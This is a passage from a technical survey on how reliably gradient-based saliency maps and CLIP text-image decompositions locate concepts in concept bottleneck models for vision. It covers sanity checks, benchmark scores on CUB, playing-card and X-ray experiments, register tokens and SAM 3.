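HiResCAM also had a fault in the same experiment: it left the lowest 61% of each image blank, although only the lowest 24% had no influence. Each row of cells covers 16 rows of pixels, so the lowest row of cells still in use, the fifth from the top, covers pixel rows 65 to 80. But the values in that row depend on pixels as far down as row 170. The pixels that can affect a cell are called its receptive field. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field of a cell in the last layer is larger than a 224-pixel photograph.

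CAM therefore gives the exact contribution of each cell to the score, but not of the pixels that determined the cell's value. Suppose the cell over a bird's tail contributes nearly all of the score for "black tail". Its value may be high because the tail is black, or because of a distinctive head 100 pixels away, and the map looks the same either way. After global average pooling, the concept layer receives the same number whichever cell the value came from, so training only on whole-image labels does little to keep a feature in the cell over the pixels that produced it.

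Pixels near the middle of a receptive field reach the cell through many more paths than pixels at its edge, and usually influence it more. This is probably why Grad-CAM so often highlights the right object, but it is less clear whether it is enough to distinguish a tail from a wing. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several kinds of map with the effect of covering patches of the image, on 2,510 PASCAL photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The result supports their claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than its rivals, but both figures are low. CAM is exact at the level of cells, so its low correlation suggests that errors arise in going from cells to pixels, though some of the disagreement may come from the covering itself. A network with small receptive fields, such as the patch-based CBM of Saralajew and colleagues,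 avoids this problem because each cell depends on only a small part of the image.

### Vision transformers and CLIP's ResNet

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because convolutional features keep their spatial arrangement. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares and keeps one vector, a patch token, for each. Researchers can still apply Grad-CAM's formulas by laying the patch tokens out as a grid and treating each entry of the vector as a feature map. But the attention layers let every patch token take in information from every other, starting with the first layer, so each token's receptive field covers the whole image almost from the start. The architecture also does not favour neighbouring squares as small convolutional filters do.

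Many transformers compute their output from one additional vector, the class token. The patch tokens output by the last layer then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. A researcher has to use patch tokens from an earlier layer, with at least one attention layer between them and the score. The gradient can then differ between tokens, even in sign, and averaging it can again produce the error in the 2 × 2 example.

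CLIP's ResNet is convolutional, but Grad-CAM is not exact for it because the network ends with attention pooling instead of an equal average over its cells. Attention pooling computes a weight for each cell from the image and takes the weighted sum. Prasse and colleagues use the ResNet-50 version of CLIP for their Grad-CAM tests, with concepts as the targets.

A simplified calculation shows how Grad-CAM can misrank cells under attention pooling. Let cᵢⱼ be the match between a cell's features and the concept, and let aᵢⱼ be the cell's attention weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. If the weights were fixed, the cell would contribute aᵢⱼcᵢⱼ to the score. Grad-CAM replaces each weight with the average weight, 1/Z, so it shows cᵢⱼ/Z. Suppose one cell has a match of 4 and a weight of 0.01, and another has a match of 2 and a weight of 0.60. The first contributes 0.04 to the score and the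 second contributes 1.2, but Grad-CAM shows the first as twice as hot. In the real network, the weights also change with the features, so a cell can affect the score by shifting attention towards or away from other cells. HiResCAM would keep the differences between the weights, but its guarantee does not cover this kind of pooling either.

### Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation

Other gradient methods give every pixel its own value and so avoid the coarse grid. Integrated Gradients compares the photograph x with a baseline x̄, typically a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight path between the two:

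IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x dt

The path matters because a score can level off. If a score rises with the redness of a pixel up to 1 and is flat after that, the plain gradient at a redness of 2 is zero, while Integrated Gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. But with a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for a black pixel, so the blackest part of a bird's black tail gets no credit, however much the score depends on it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back one layer at a time, dividing it among the units that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels. In networks whose units set negative values to zero and add no constants, one common version of LRP gives the same result as multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

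### The randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the trained model. They had noticed that an edge detector, which uses no model, can produce pictures very similar to some published explanations. They first replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. They then trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot explain what the network learned.

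Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation output by the Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The signs of their values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible as several more blocks were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to multiplying by the image, since even random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird look like a bird. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reached the same explanation in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*.

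Grad-CAM passed less clearly than later citations suggest. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, compares the local structure of two images. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps from the ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that the heat is in the right place. In the 2 × 2 example, the Grad-CAM map changes when the weights change, but it is still wrong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM had passed these checks, but it still marked animals in the dead zone in their experiments.

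A simple change can also be enough to make a method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made both LRP and the product of gradient and input pass by letting the class labels compete for each pixel and setting to zero the pixels that seemed irrelevant to the chosen label.

Failing the check is also hard to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained and an untrained network might both correctly highlight it. They built tasks using images of two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where the right answer depended on only one of them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and untrained networks, and its maps for the trained ones marked the right object. They conclude that the check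 may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients at predicting the effect of covering parts of the image, even though these methods do poorly on the test that randomises the weights. They offer two reasons why the two tests disagree. First, the randomisation test favours noisy methods, because two noisy maps never resemble each other and pure noise therefore gets an excellent score. Second, randomising the upper layers changes the network's output less than one might expect. In a ResNet-34, where connections carry signals around each layer, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

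Researchers still use the checks but expect less of them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a VGG-16 as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. A map that ignores the weights cannot explain the model, but "necessary" is too strong for the test as researchers usually score it, because a faithful map may change little when the randomised network still behaves much like the original.

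## What gradient maps have shown about concept bottleneck models

Since 2021, several research groups have drawn gradient maps for the concept scores of trained CBMs. Many of these maps highlight the wrong place, such as the whole bird, its eye, or even a different bird. The researchers mostly concluded that the models do not use the parts that the concepts name. They may well be right, but this conclusion follows only if the maps are accurate. Only one of the experiments, which used playing cards, had a known right answer to check the maps against. The problem is still open, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, reports that a 2025 review of concept-based models lists spatial grounding among the key challenges.

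### Whole birds and eyes

Margeloiu and colleagues trained joint and independent CBMs on the 112 class-level concepts of CUB. They traced the concept scores back to the pixels using plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. They did not use Grad-CAM. CUB splits a property such as wing pattern into separate yes-or-no concepts (solid, spotted, striped), so they made a map for each pattern and averaged the three.

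For "wing pattern", the averaged map covered the entire bird in both models. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

Their evidence was a handful of pictures, with no measurement over the whole dataset. They showed only images for which both models had predicted the concept correctly, so wrong predictions cannot explain the maps. But those images came from the training set, where a model is most likely to have memorised the species and its list of labels. Averaging the maps is also a problem, because a striped wing is neither solid nor spotted, so two of the three maps in the average explain low scores for patterns the bird does not have. Some heat outside the wing is legitimate, because a network has to use the rest of the bird to tell a striped wing from a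 striped breast.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the exercise with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They trained four CBMs with VGG-16 networks on the same birds, and the models predicted between 94.9% and 96.9% of the concept labels correctly. The relevance again covered most of the bird, but strong values, positive or negative, were most common at the eye.

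Concepts with similar scores had similar maps. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, "brown crown" scored 0.9973 and "pointed wings" 0.9980, and their maps looked much alike. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model predicts both concepts from the same features. This would fit the patch-based CBM of Saralajew and colleagues, in which the scores for tail concepts came mostly from the head. But LRP maps can also look alike because they share the outline of the photograph, so the resemblance is weak evidence about the model.

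The 2023 study also measured the distance from the strongest point of each map to the keypoint of the named part. In images 299 pixels wide, the average distance was about 100 pixels for LRP, about the same for plain gradients, and roughly 130 pixels for Integrated Gradients. A randomly placed point would be 114 pixels away on average from a keypoint at the exact centre of the image, and further from a keypoint anywhere else. LRP's strongest points were therefore only a little closer than random points, and those of Integrated Gradients may have been no closer.

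Furby and colleagues thought the class-level labels were a likely cause. They proposed two follow-up experiments: training on instance-level labels, and removing a concept from the image to see whether its score changes.

### A benchmark on eight networks

Huang, Song and colleagues made a larger comparison in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their opening example is a bird that a CBM correctly scored as having a grey forehead. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird's underparts, and removing the head from the image lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

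To measure how common this is, they cropped each CUB photograph to the bird and resized the crops so that all the birds were about equally large. They then centred a box of 90 × 90 pixels on the strongest point of each concept's map and counted a hit if the annotated part lay inside it. With C concepts, and Iᶜ the set of images that contain concept c, the score is

S = (1/C) Σᶜ (1/|Iᶜ|) Σₓ 1[the part for c lies inside the box],

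where the inner sum runs over the images x in Iᶜ. Every concept counts equally, however rare it is.

They tested five convolutional networks and three vision transformers. Four of the five CBM designs already existed: the original CBM; the label-free CBM; the hard CBM, which passes only yes-or-no values to the label predictor; and the post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to a network already trained for another purpose. The fifth design, their own, compares each cell of the last feature map with learned part patterns and computes the concept scores from the best matches. Its full version adds training terms that keep the feature map aligned with the image and push concepts of different parts towards different places.

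| Model | Convolutional networks (%) | Vision transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, basic version | 43.2–47.2 | 30.2–34.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, full version | 62.8–70.5 | 42.4–47.2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude from the first row that most concepts of the original CBM are untrustworthy. The scores are low. In a crop 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, the box covers 16% of the image, so a randomly placed peak would score at most 16%. The original CBM scores a little better than that on the convolutional networks and no better on the transformers. But the score counts image-concept pairs, so it doesn't show how many concepts are untrustworthy. A score of 25% could mean that a quarter of the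 concepts are always in the right place, or that every concept is in the right place a quarter of the time.

The lower rows of the table differ in both the model and the method used to make the maps. For the four older designs, Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses only positive gradients, while their own model's maps show how well each cell matches the learned parts. They chose Grad-CAM++ because it gave the older designs their best scores, a choice that favors those designs. But Grad-CAM++ leaves out the feature maps that count against the concept, so it is not exact even in networks where ordinary Grad-CAM is. Some of the gap between the older designs and the new one may therefore come from the difference in map methods.

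The transformer results make this more likely. The four older designs learn their concepts in quite different ways, yet all drop to between 10% and 18% on transformers, even though they classify the birds about as well as before. A map method that works badly on transformers would produce this pattern. The new model also drops, but much less.

Comparing the older designs on a single network is more informative, because the map method stays the same. On a DenseNet-121, the original CBM scores 24.6% and the post-hoc CBM 46.4%, although they classify the birds almost equally well (78.8% and 79.3%). Most of the 21.8-point gap probably comes from the models themselves.

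### Concepts cut out of photographs

The CBMs above start from a list of names. *DCBM*, short for *Data-Efficient Visual Concept Bottleneck Models*, starts from pieces of images and adds the names at the end. Prasse and colleagues take up to 50 training images per class and use a segmentation or detection model to divide each one into objects and parts. They crop these pieces out, turn each crop into a vector with CLIP's image encoder, and sort the vectors into clusters, usually 2,048 of them. The median vector of cluster j becomes the concept vector cⱼ. For a new image with CLIP embedding u, the concept score is

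aⱼ = (u · cⱼ) / ‖cⱼ‖²,

and a linear layer predicts the class from these scores.

They name each concept by searching a list of common English words for the one whose CLIP embedding is most similar to cⱼ. The name does not affect the score. They locate the concept by computing a Grad-CAM map with the concept as its target. A concept can therefore have a good map and a bad name, or the reverse.

Some concept names are odd. For a photograph of a hockey rink, the five most important concepts are named "thirds" (twice), "epoxy", "stick" and "sktes". Prasse and colleagues point out that hockey has three periods, which may explain "thirds", but a reader who saw only the word would be unlikely to guess that the model had detected part of a hockey scene. The concepts for a herring gull include "rocks" and "gull", but also "clicking". Prasse and colleagues advise giving the picture of a concept more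 weight than its name.

Other concepts are not in the image at all. For a photograph of an ambulance, the second most important concept is a cluster of crops showing a stethoscope, although no stethoscope is visible. CLIP gives ambulances and stethoscopes similar embeddings, presumably because they appear in similar contexts, and the concept score comes from the embedding of the whole image. Prasse and colleagues say that all CBMs built on CLIP can make this error. A Grad-CAM map would not reliably reveal the error, because the map for "stethoscope" could still highlight part of the ambulance.

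Prasse and colleagues tested the maps with the Grid Pointing Game, using four images from the same dataset in each grid. They made Grad-CAM maps for the five most important concepts of one image and measured the share of the heat that fell on that image. Chance would give a share of 0.25. The share was 0.65 on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and hockey rinks, and 0.34 on CUB. They conclude that the concepts can be localised in test images.

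The result for scenes supports this, at least at the scale of a quarter of the grid, since each wrong image received only about 0.12 of the heat. On CUB, each wrong bird received 0.22, not far below the 0.34 for the right one. As Prasse and colleagues note, the other birds may share the concept. If m of the other three images show it equally strongly, a perfect map scores 1/(1 + m), which is 0.33 when m is 2. The CUB result could come from a perfect map of a widely shared concept or a poor map of a rare one. Checking which birds in each grid had the concept would distinguish these cases, but Prasse and colleagues don't report doing so.

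They also measured how often the map's highest value fell in the correct quarter, but the paper gives two sets of figures. The table has 0.6551 for Places365 and 0.3445 for CUB, while the text has 0.7028 and 0.4988, and both sets remain in the published version. The discrepancy matters most for CUB's bird images, where the peak was in the correct quarter either about a third or about half of the time.

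The grid results cover only one of the three CLIP models that Prasse and colleagues used, the ResNet-50, for which Grad-CAM is not exact. The hockey, gull and ambulance explanations come from a different CBM, built on the transformer ViT-L/14, which has no location scores. That CBM classifies 81.8% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 61.4% for the ResNet-50 version.

*Aligning Visual and Semantic Interpretability through Visually Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models* (Knab, Prasse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, also tested whether the background inside the crops matters. On CUB, it compared keeping everything in a crop's bounding box with blanking out what lay around the object, for each combination of three CLIP models and four segmentation models. Keeping the background gave slightly better classification in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the largest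 difference, 3.0 percentage points, favoured removing it.

The choice therefore makes little difference to accuracy. But the test images kept their backgrounds in both cases, and the researchers report no maps for this experiment. A concept built from a clean crop of a beak could still score highly because of the branch behind the bird.

In a related test, they removed every concept close to the word "stone" and retrained the model. Its accuracy on CUB stayed at 81.8%, and removing the concepts close to "gull" raised it by 0.4 points. The explanations for a gull no longer listed the removed concepts. However, the scores for the remaining concepts come from an embedding of the whole image, including any stones, so the model may still use the same information through those concepts.

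### A bad map or a bad model

Knab and colleagues treat a Grad-CAM map as informative whichever part of the image it highlights. They take a map that highlights the expected region as confirmation that the person and the model understand the concept in the same way, and any other map as insight into the model's inner workings. On this reading, the map itself can never be wrong. Margeloiu and colleagues more cautiously wrote that existing methods may be ill-equipped for CBMs. If so, their own maps only weakly support their claim that the concepts correspond to nothing meaningful in the image.

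Applying several methods to a single model can expose map error. When Furby and colleagues did this in 2023, the peaks from Integrated Gradients were about a third further from the keypoints than those from LRP. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the maps. The 100 pixels that still separate LRP's peaks from the keypoints could be due to either the model or the map. Agreement between methods doesn't rule out map error, because the three that missed the bird's leg all rely on gradients and may share a weakness.

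A better check is to use images in which the location of the evidence for each concept is known. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, generated 10,000 pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the 52 cards, and the class was the type of poker hand. In one version they drew the cards at random, so any two cards gave almost no information about the third. A VGG-11 network got 99.93% of the concept labels right. Always answering "absent" would give 94%, but at 99.93% the network can have missed at most about one card in 85. It must have recognised each card from the card itself, so we know where the evidence is without using a map.

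LRP did fairly well on this test. For most concepts, it placed between 70% and 80% of the positive relevance on the correct card, where an even spread over the three cards would give 33%. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was between 30% and 40%. The 20% to 30% on the wrong cards is probably mostly map error, though those cards may have had a small effect on the score.

Furby and colleagues then changed the dataset so that each of six types of hand always consisted of the same three cards, with only 11 different cards used in total. The Two and Four of Hearts, for example, appeared only together, so their labels were identical in every image and the network could not learn from training which card was which. It still got 99.99% of the concept labels right, slightly more than before.

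The LRP maps were now wrong for most concepts. The clearest exceptions were the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades, which each appeared in two hands with different companions, so the network could learn to tell them apart. The Five of Clubs also scored well, but only because the other concepts in its hand relied on the same card. LRP had found the right cards when the network was forced to use them, so this network most likely did use the wrong ones.

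A test that doesn't use maps supports this. It compares how well the learned scores and the true labels predict other concepts, with 0 meaning no difference. The result was 0.26 for the fixed hands and between 0.19 and 0.21 for the other versions. In the fixed-hand model, the score for the Four of Clubs even predicted the Six and Nine of Diamonds, which belong to another hand.

Only the playing-card experiment can clearly distinguish a bad map from a bad model. It shows that when concepts always appear together, a CBM can predict nearly all of them correctly using the wrong part of the image. CUB's class-level labels create the same problem, and many are also false for individual photographs, whereas every labelled card was visible. It is therefore plausible that CBMs trained on CUB are badly grounded. But the experiment tested LRP on simple artificial images, so it gives no error rate for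 Grad-CAM or for photographs of birds.

For a more realistic test, Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with 13 observations such as "fracture" and "lung opacity" as the concepts. They trained one set of models on the original instance-level labels, which software had extracted from radiology reports. For the class-level versions, they kept only the most common combination of three, four or five concepts, so that those concepts always appeared together.

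The maps for different concepts were clearly different with instance-level labels but nearly identical with class-level labels. They were made with Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues, so their fine detail may depend more on the X-ray than on the model. But that can't explain why the same method gave distinct maps for one model and matching maps for the other. The difference must come from training, but the labels may not be the only cause, because the class-level versions also had far fewer images, only 636 for the five-concept version.

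The X-ray study is much less clear about whether the maps were in the right place. For every concept, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlines drawn by two radiologists. Instance-level training did better for some concepts, such as "consolidation", and class-level training did better for others, such as "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues explain the better class-level results by noting that a model that uses the same region for every concept will score well on any concept that belongs in that region.

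In one example, the map for "support devices" missed the device, but the model had given the concept a score below 0.5, so it had not detected the device. For the concepts that a model did detect, nobody knows which pixels it used, so the low overlap could come from the map or the model.

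## How text-image alignment turns a concept's name into a map

Unlike Grad-CAM, text-image alignment locates a concept by comparing its name with parts of the image. CLIP, which most label-free CBMs already use, is trained to match whole images with captions. Each training step raises the similarity between each image in a batch and its own caption, and lowers its similarity to the other captions. This comparison needs only one vector per image, which the transformer versions of CLIP compute from the class token. It does not use the patch tokens from the last layer, so training does not force the token for a patch of tail to match the words "black tail".

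Researchers turn a concept's name into a map in several ways. Some compare each patch token with the text, some split the CLIP score into each patch's contribution, and some replace CLIP with a model trained on boxes or masks. The resulting maps can look alike, but only the second method shows what a CLIP-based CBM used, and the third is the only one that uses a model trained to locate things.

### Comparing each patch with the words

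The simplest map applies CLIP's own similarity measure to the patches. If zᵢ is the patch token at position i, P is the matrix that turns the class token into the image embedding, and v is the text embedding, the map is

mᵢ = (P zᵢ · v) / (‖P zᵢ‖ ‖v‖).

The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, so the map has 256 cells of 14 × 14 pixels. This is finer than the 49 cells of a ResNet's last layer, but the values are less trustworthy because CLIP learned P for the class token, and P may not give meaningful results for patch tokens.

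The raw map can highlight background because the attention layers mix information between patches. By the last layer, the token for a patch of sky may hold information about the whole picture, including the bird, so it may match "black tail" as well as the tail's own token does. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 then exaggerates small differences. If the similarity is 0.22 on the tail, 0.25 on one patch of sky and 0.15 at its lowest, the rescaled values are 0.7 for the tail and 1 for the sky.

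One fix is to use value vectors instead of the finished patch tokens. In an attention layer, every token produces a value vector, and the class token takes a weighted average of them. The last layer's value vectors therefore contribute to the image embedding, and training makes them useful for it. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) note that these vectors keep some spatial detail but are noisy. To smooth them, they average each patch with the patches that have similar features in DINO, an image network trained without captions. A small convolutional layer learns to predict those similarities from CLIP's own patches, so DINO does not have to run on each new image.

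Smoothing should remove an isolated high-scoring patch of sky. It may also blur distinctions that a bird CBM needs, since a tail and a back with the same plumage are likely to count as similar. The averaging pattern comes from DINO, so the smoothed map reflects both DINO and CLIP.

### Splitting the CLIP score

Each layer of a vision transformer computes an update from the current tokens and adds it to them, so the final class token is the sum of its starting value and all the updates added to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to split the image embedding into contributions from each patch.

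Let c be the starting class token, aₗ what the attention part of layer l adds to it, and bₗ what the other part of the layer adds, a small network called the MLP that works on each token separately. The image embedding u is then

u = P c + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P bₗ.

The attention part also splits up. It consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each one adds a weighted sum over the tokens:

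aₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ α(i,l,h) W(l,h) z(i,l−1).

Here z(i,l−1) is token i as it enters layer l, W(l,h) is a fixed matrix for attention head h, and α(i,l,h) is the attention weight that the head gives to token i. The weights of one head add up to 1. Multiplying by the text embedding v and dividing by both lengths turns each term into a share of the CLIP score:

A(i,l,h) = α(i,l,h) × (P W(l,h) z(i,l−1) · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

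S(I,T) = Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ A(i,l,h) + ε

Kazmierczak and colleagues write the score in this form, with ε as the remainder for the starting class token and the MLPs. For ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and 257 tokens, the triple sum has nearly 100,000 terms. Summing them over layers and heads gives one number per token, and arranging those numbers on the patch grid produces the map.

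CLIP also contains normalisation steps, which rescale a token by its own mean and standard deviation and would stop the terms from simply adding up. Gandelsman and colleagues record both values for a given image and treat them as constants, so the terms still add up exactly for that image.

A toy model shows the arithmetic. It has two layers with one attention head each, and its image has three patches, showing a tail, a beak and a branch. The text is "black tail". Each entry is an attention weight times the match between that token and the text:

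| Token | Earlier layer | Later layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.060 | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Beak | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 | 0.076 |
| Branch | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.2 × −0.05 = −0.010 | −0.004 |
| Class token | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.002 |

The terms add up to 0.144, and a remainder of 0.016 brings the CLIP score to 0.16. The beak contributed slightly more to the score for "black tail" than the tail did, and the branch lowered the score a little. The class token also attends to itself, and the 0.002 from this has no position on the map.

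In the earlier layer, the beak matches the text almost as well as the tail (0.10 against 0.12), but the tail contributes six times as much because the class token gives it more attention weight. A map of value vectors omits these weights, so it would show the two patches as nearly equal. Grad-CAM has a similar fault when it averages over a network's attention pooling.

### How much the split explains

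The map is useful only if the remainder contains nothing important. To check this, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced everything the MLPs add directly to the output with its average over the ImageNet validation images. ViT-L/14's accuracy at naming ImageNet classes fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. When they also did this to the class token's attention to itself, accuracy fell to 73.87%. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

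This test shows that the remainder ε varies little in ways that affect the choice of class. It doesn't show that the terms in ε are small, as Kazmierczak and colleagues call them, because replacing a term with its average leaves any constant part in place, and that constant could be large. Concepts may also be more sensitive to the remainder than classes are, because a black tail differs from a brown one much less than most pairs of ImageNet classes differ from each other.

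Gandelsman and colleagues then tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using the class name as the text. The mean IoU was 54.5% for the decomposition, 44.5% for Grad-CAM and 47.5% for the best of the other methods. However, the raw attention of the class token, which does not use the text, reached 43.8%. Much of the score on this dataset therefore comes from finding the main object regardless of its name, which is not enough to locate a part such as a bird's tail.

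They also subtracted from each map the average map over all ImageNet class names. This removes patches that match every text equally well, which probably helps to suppress background. But the corrected map explains how far a concept's score exceeds the average score for those class names. If a CBM uses the plain CLIP score as its concept score, the uncorrected map is the accurate one, even if it looks worse.

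The score can also be split by attention head. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for the texts that best described each head's output and found that some heads specialise. In ViT-L/14, one responds to colours, one to shapes, one to textures, and one to things like legs, jackets and helmets. For the text "black tail", a colour head could add to the score wherever something is black, and an object head wherever there is a tail. Since the score is a sum and the formula doesn't require both words to match the same patch, a black crown and a brown tail could together produce a fairly high value. The experiments did not test this case.

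Some heads respond to the setting of a photograph. Gandelsman and colleagues had ViT-L/14 sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes CUB birds onto land or water scenes. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and scene was 47.7%. Averaging out these location heads raised this to 72.9%, while averaging out ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries. A good part of the background's contribution to the bird's score therefore came through the heads that the decomposition had linked to location.

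The decomposition counts only direct effects. It credits the position where the class token picked up information, but that information may have come from somewhere else. An early layer can copy information about the tail's colour into the token for a patch of sky, and if the class token later attends to that patch, the map marks the sky. A highlighted cell on the tail may also hold information about the head, as with CAM.

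The map also holds the attention weights fixed at their values for this image. In the toy example, hiding the beak would not just subtract 0.076 from the score, because the class token would spread the freed weight over the other patches and the later tokens would change too. The map therefore shows exactly how this score came about, but only roughly how the score would change if part of the image changed.

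### Register tokens

The worst case of misplaced information involves a few tokens with a much larger norm (vector length) than their neighbours. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports these tokens in transformers trained with and without labels, mostly in plain background such as sky or a blank wall. The paper concludes that the network reuses these patches, which contain little visual information, as storage for its internal computations.

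Tokens that store information about the whole picture show up on a map as bright specks in empty areas. Cosine similarity removes the effect of a token's length but not its direction, so a sky token that stores this information can still match "black tail". The decomposition counts any score that the class token draws from the stored information as a contribution from the sky, which is a real part of the score but doesn't show where the tail is.

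Darcet and colleagues fixed the problem by training networks with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, which take over the storage and don't correspond to any location in the image. This fix requires retraining, so it doesn't help explain a CBM built on an existing CLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activations. A map from the edited network explains the original CBM only if the edit barely changes the concept scores, which a researcher can check.

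Kazmierczak and colleagues filter the maps without changing the network, as the first step of CHILI, their method for reweighting the decomposition. They replace each cell with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it and set aside the difference as the register part. This removes a single bright speck because one outlier has little effect on the median of nine values. The filter can also easily erase a small concept, such as a beak 20 pixels long and 10 high, which has about the area of one patch in ViT-L/14.

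It is also not always clear which tokens count as registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers under that rule, so finding them is not enough to show that a model uses background patches for storage.

### Models trained to find things

Open-vocabulary detectors and segmenters avoid much of this trouble because their training includes positions. Given a phrase, a detector returns boxes and a segmenter returns masks. Grounding DINO, one of the models described in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (Dabaja and Celik, 2026), is a transformer detector pre-trained to connect phrases with boxes. It can take several names at once and encodes them so that they interfere less with each other. Since it outputs only boxes, researchers often pass them to a separate segmenter to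 get outlines.

Meta's *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) does both steps in one model. Given a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", it returns a mask for every matching object. It first uses attention to adjust the image features according to the phrase. Two hundred learned vectors, called object queries, are then combined with those features, and each produces a box, a mask and a score for one candidate object. The training data included 5.2 million images with 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases, plus larger sets of automatically labelled and existing data.

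SAM 3 also separates presence from position. Carion and colleagues reason that recognising a concept often takes context from the whole image, while outlining it is a local task, so asking each query to do both creates a conflict. They added one presence token that estimates whether the phrase applies anywhere in the image. The final score for query i is

p(query i matches) = p(query i matches | concept is present) × p(concept is present).

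For a photo of a swimming duck and the phrase "orange legs", SAM 3 might give its best query a local score of 0.90 but a presence score of only 0.05. The product is 0.045, far below the threshold of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use, so SAM 3 returns no mask. Grad-CAM and the CLIP maps have no equivalent check for whether the concept is present. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) includes "none" as an explicit answer in its benchmark of concept maps, which also covers shadows, mirrors and edges.

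If the presence score for the duck were wrongly 0.80, the product would be 0.72 and a mask would appear on the water or the body. The local score may not prevent this, because SAM 3 learns it only from images to which the phrase applies. The presence token uses the whole image and could produce a high score for legs because the image shows a duck, just as a CBM can.

Carion and colleagues reduced that risk by training with hard negatives, phrases that are plausible for an image but wrong. They measured presence with a correlation between predicted and true presence, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and position with an F1 score that counts a mask as correct only if it overlaps the true one well enough. Using 30 hard negatives per image instead of none raised the presence correlation from 0.44 to 0.68, but the position score only from 62.4 to 62.8. In a separate comparison, adding the presence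 token raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82 and lowered the position score from 65.4 to 63.4. A model can therefore get better at judging whether a concept is present without getting better at locating it.

### Parts and attributes

Most CBM concepts for birds name a part and an attribute, such as "black tail". Current models locate whole objects much better than parts. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that SAM 3, given text prompts, achieved an average IoU of 85.3% for whole objects. For parts, its average was 71.1% on the InstructPart dataset, 53.9% on PartImageNet and 33.1% on Pascal-Part.

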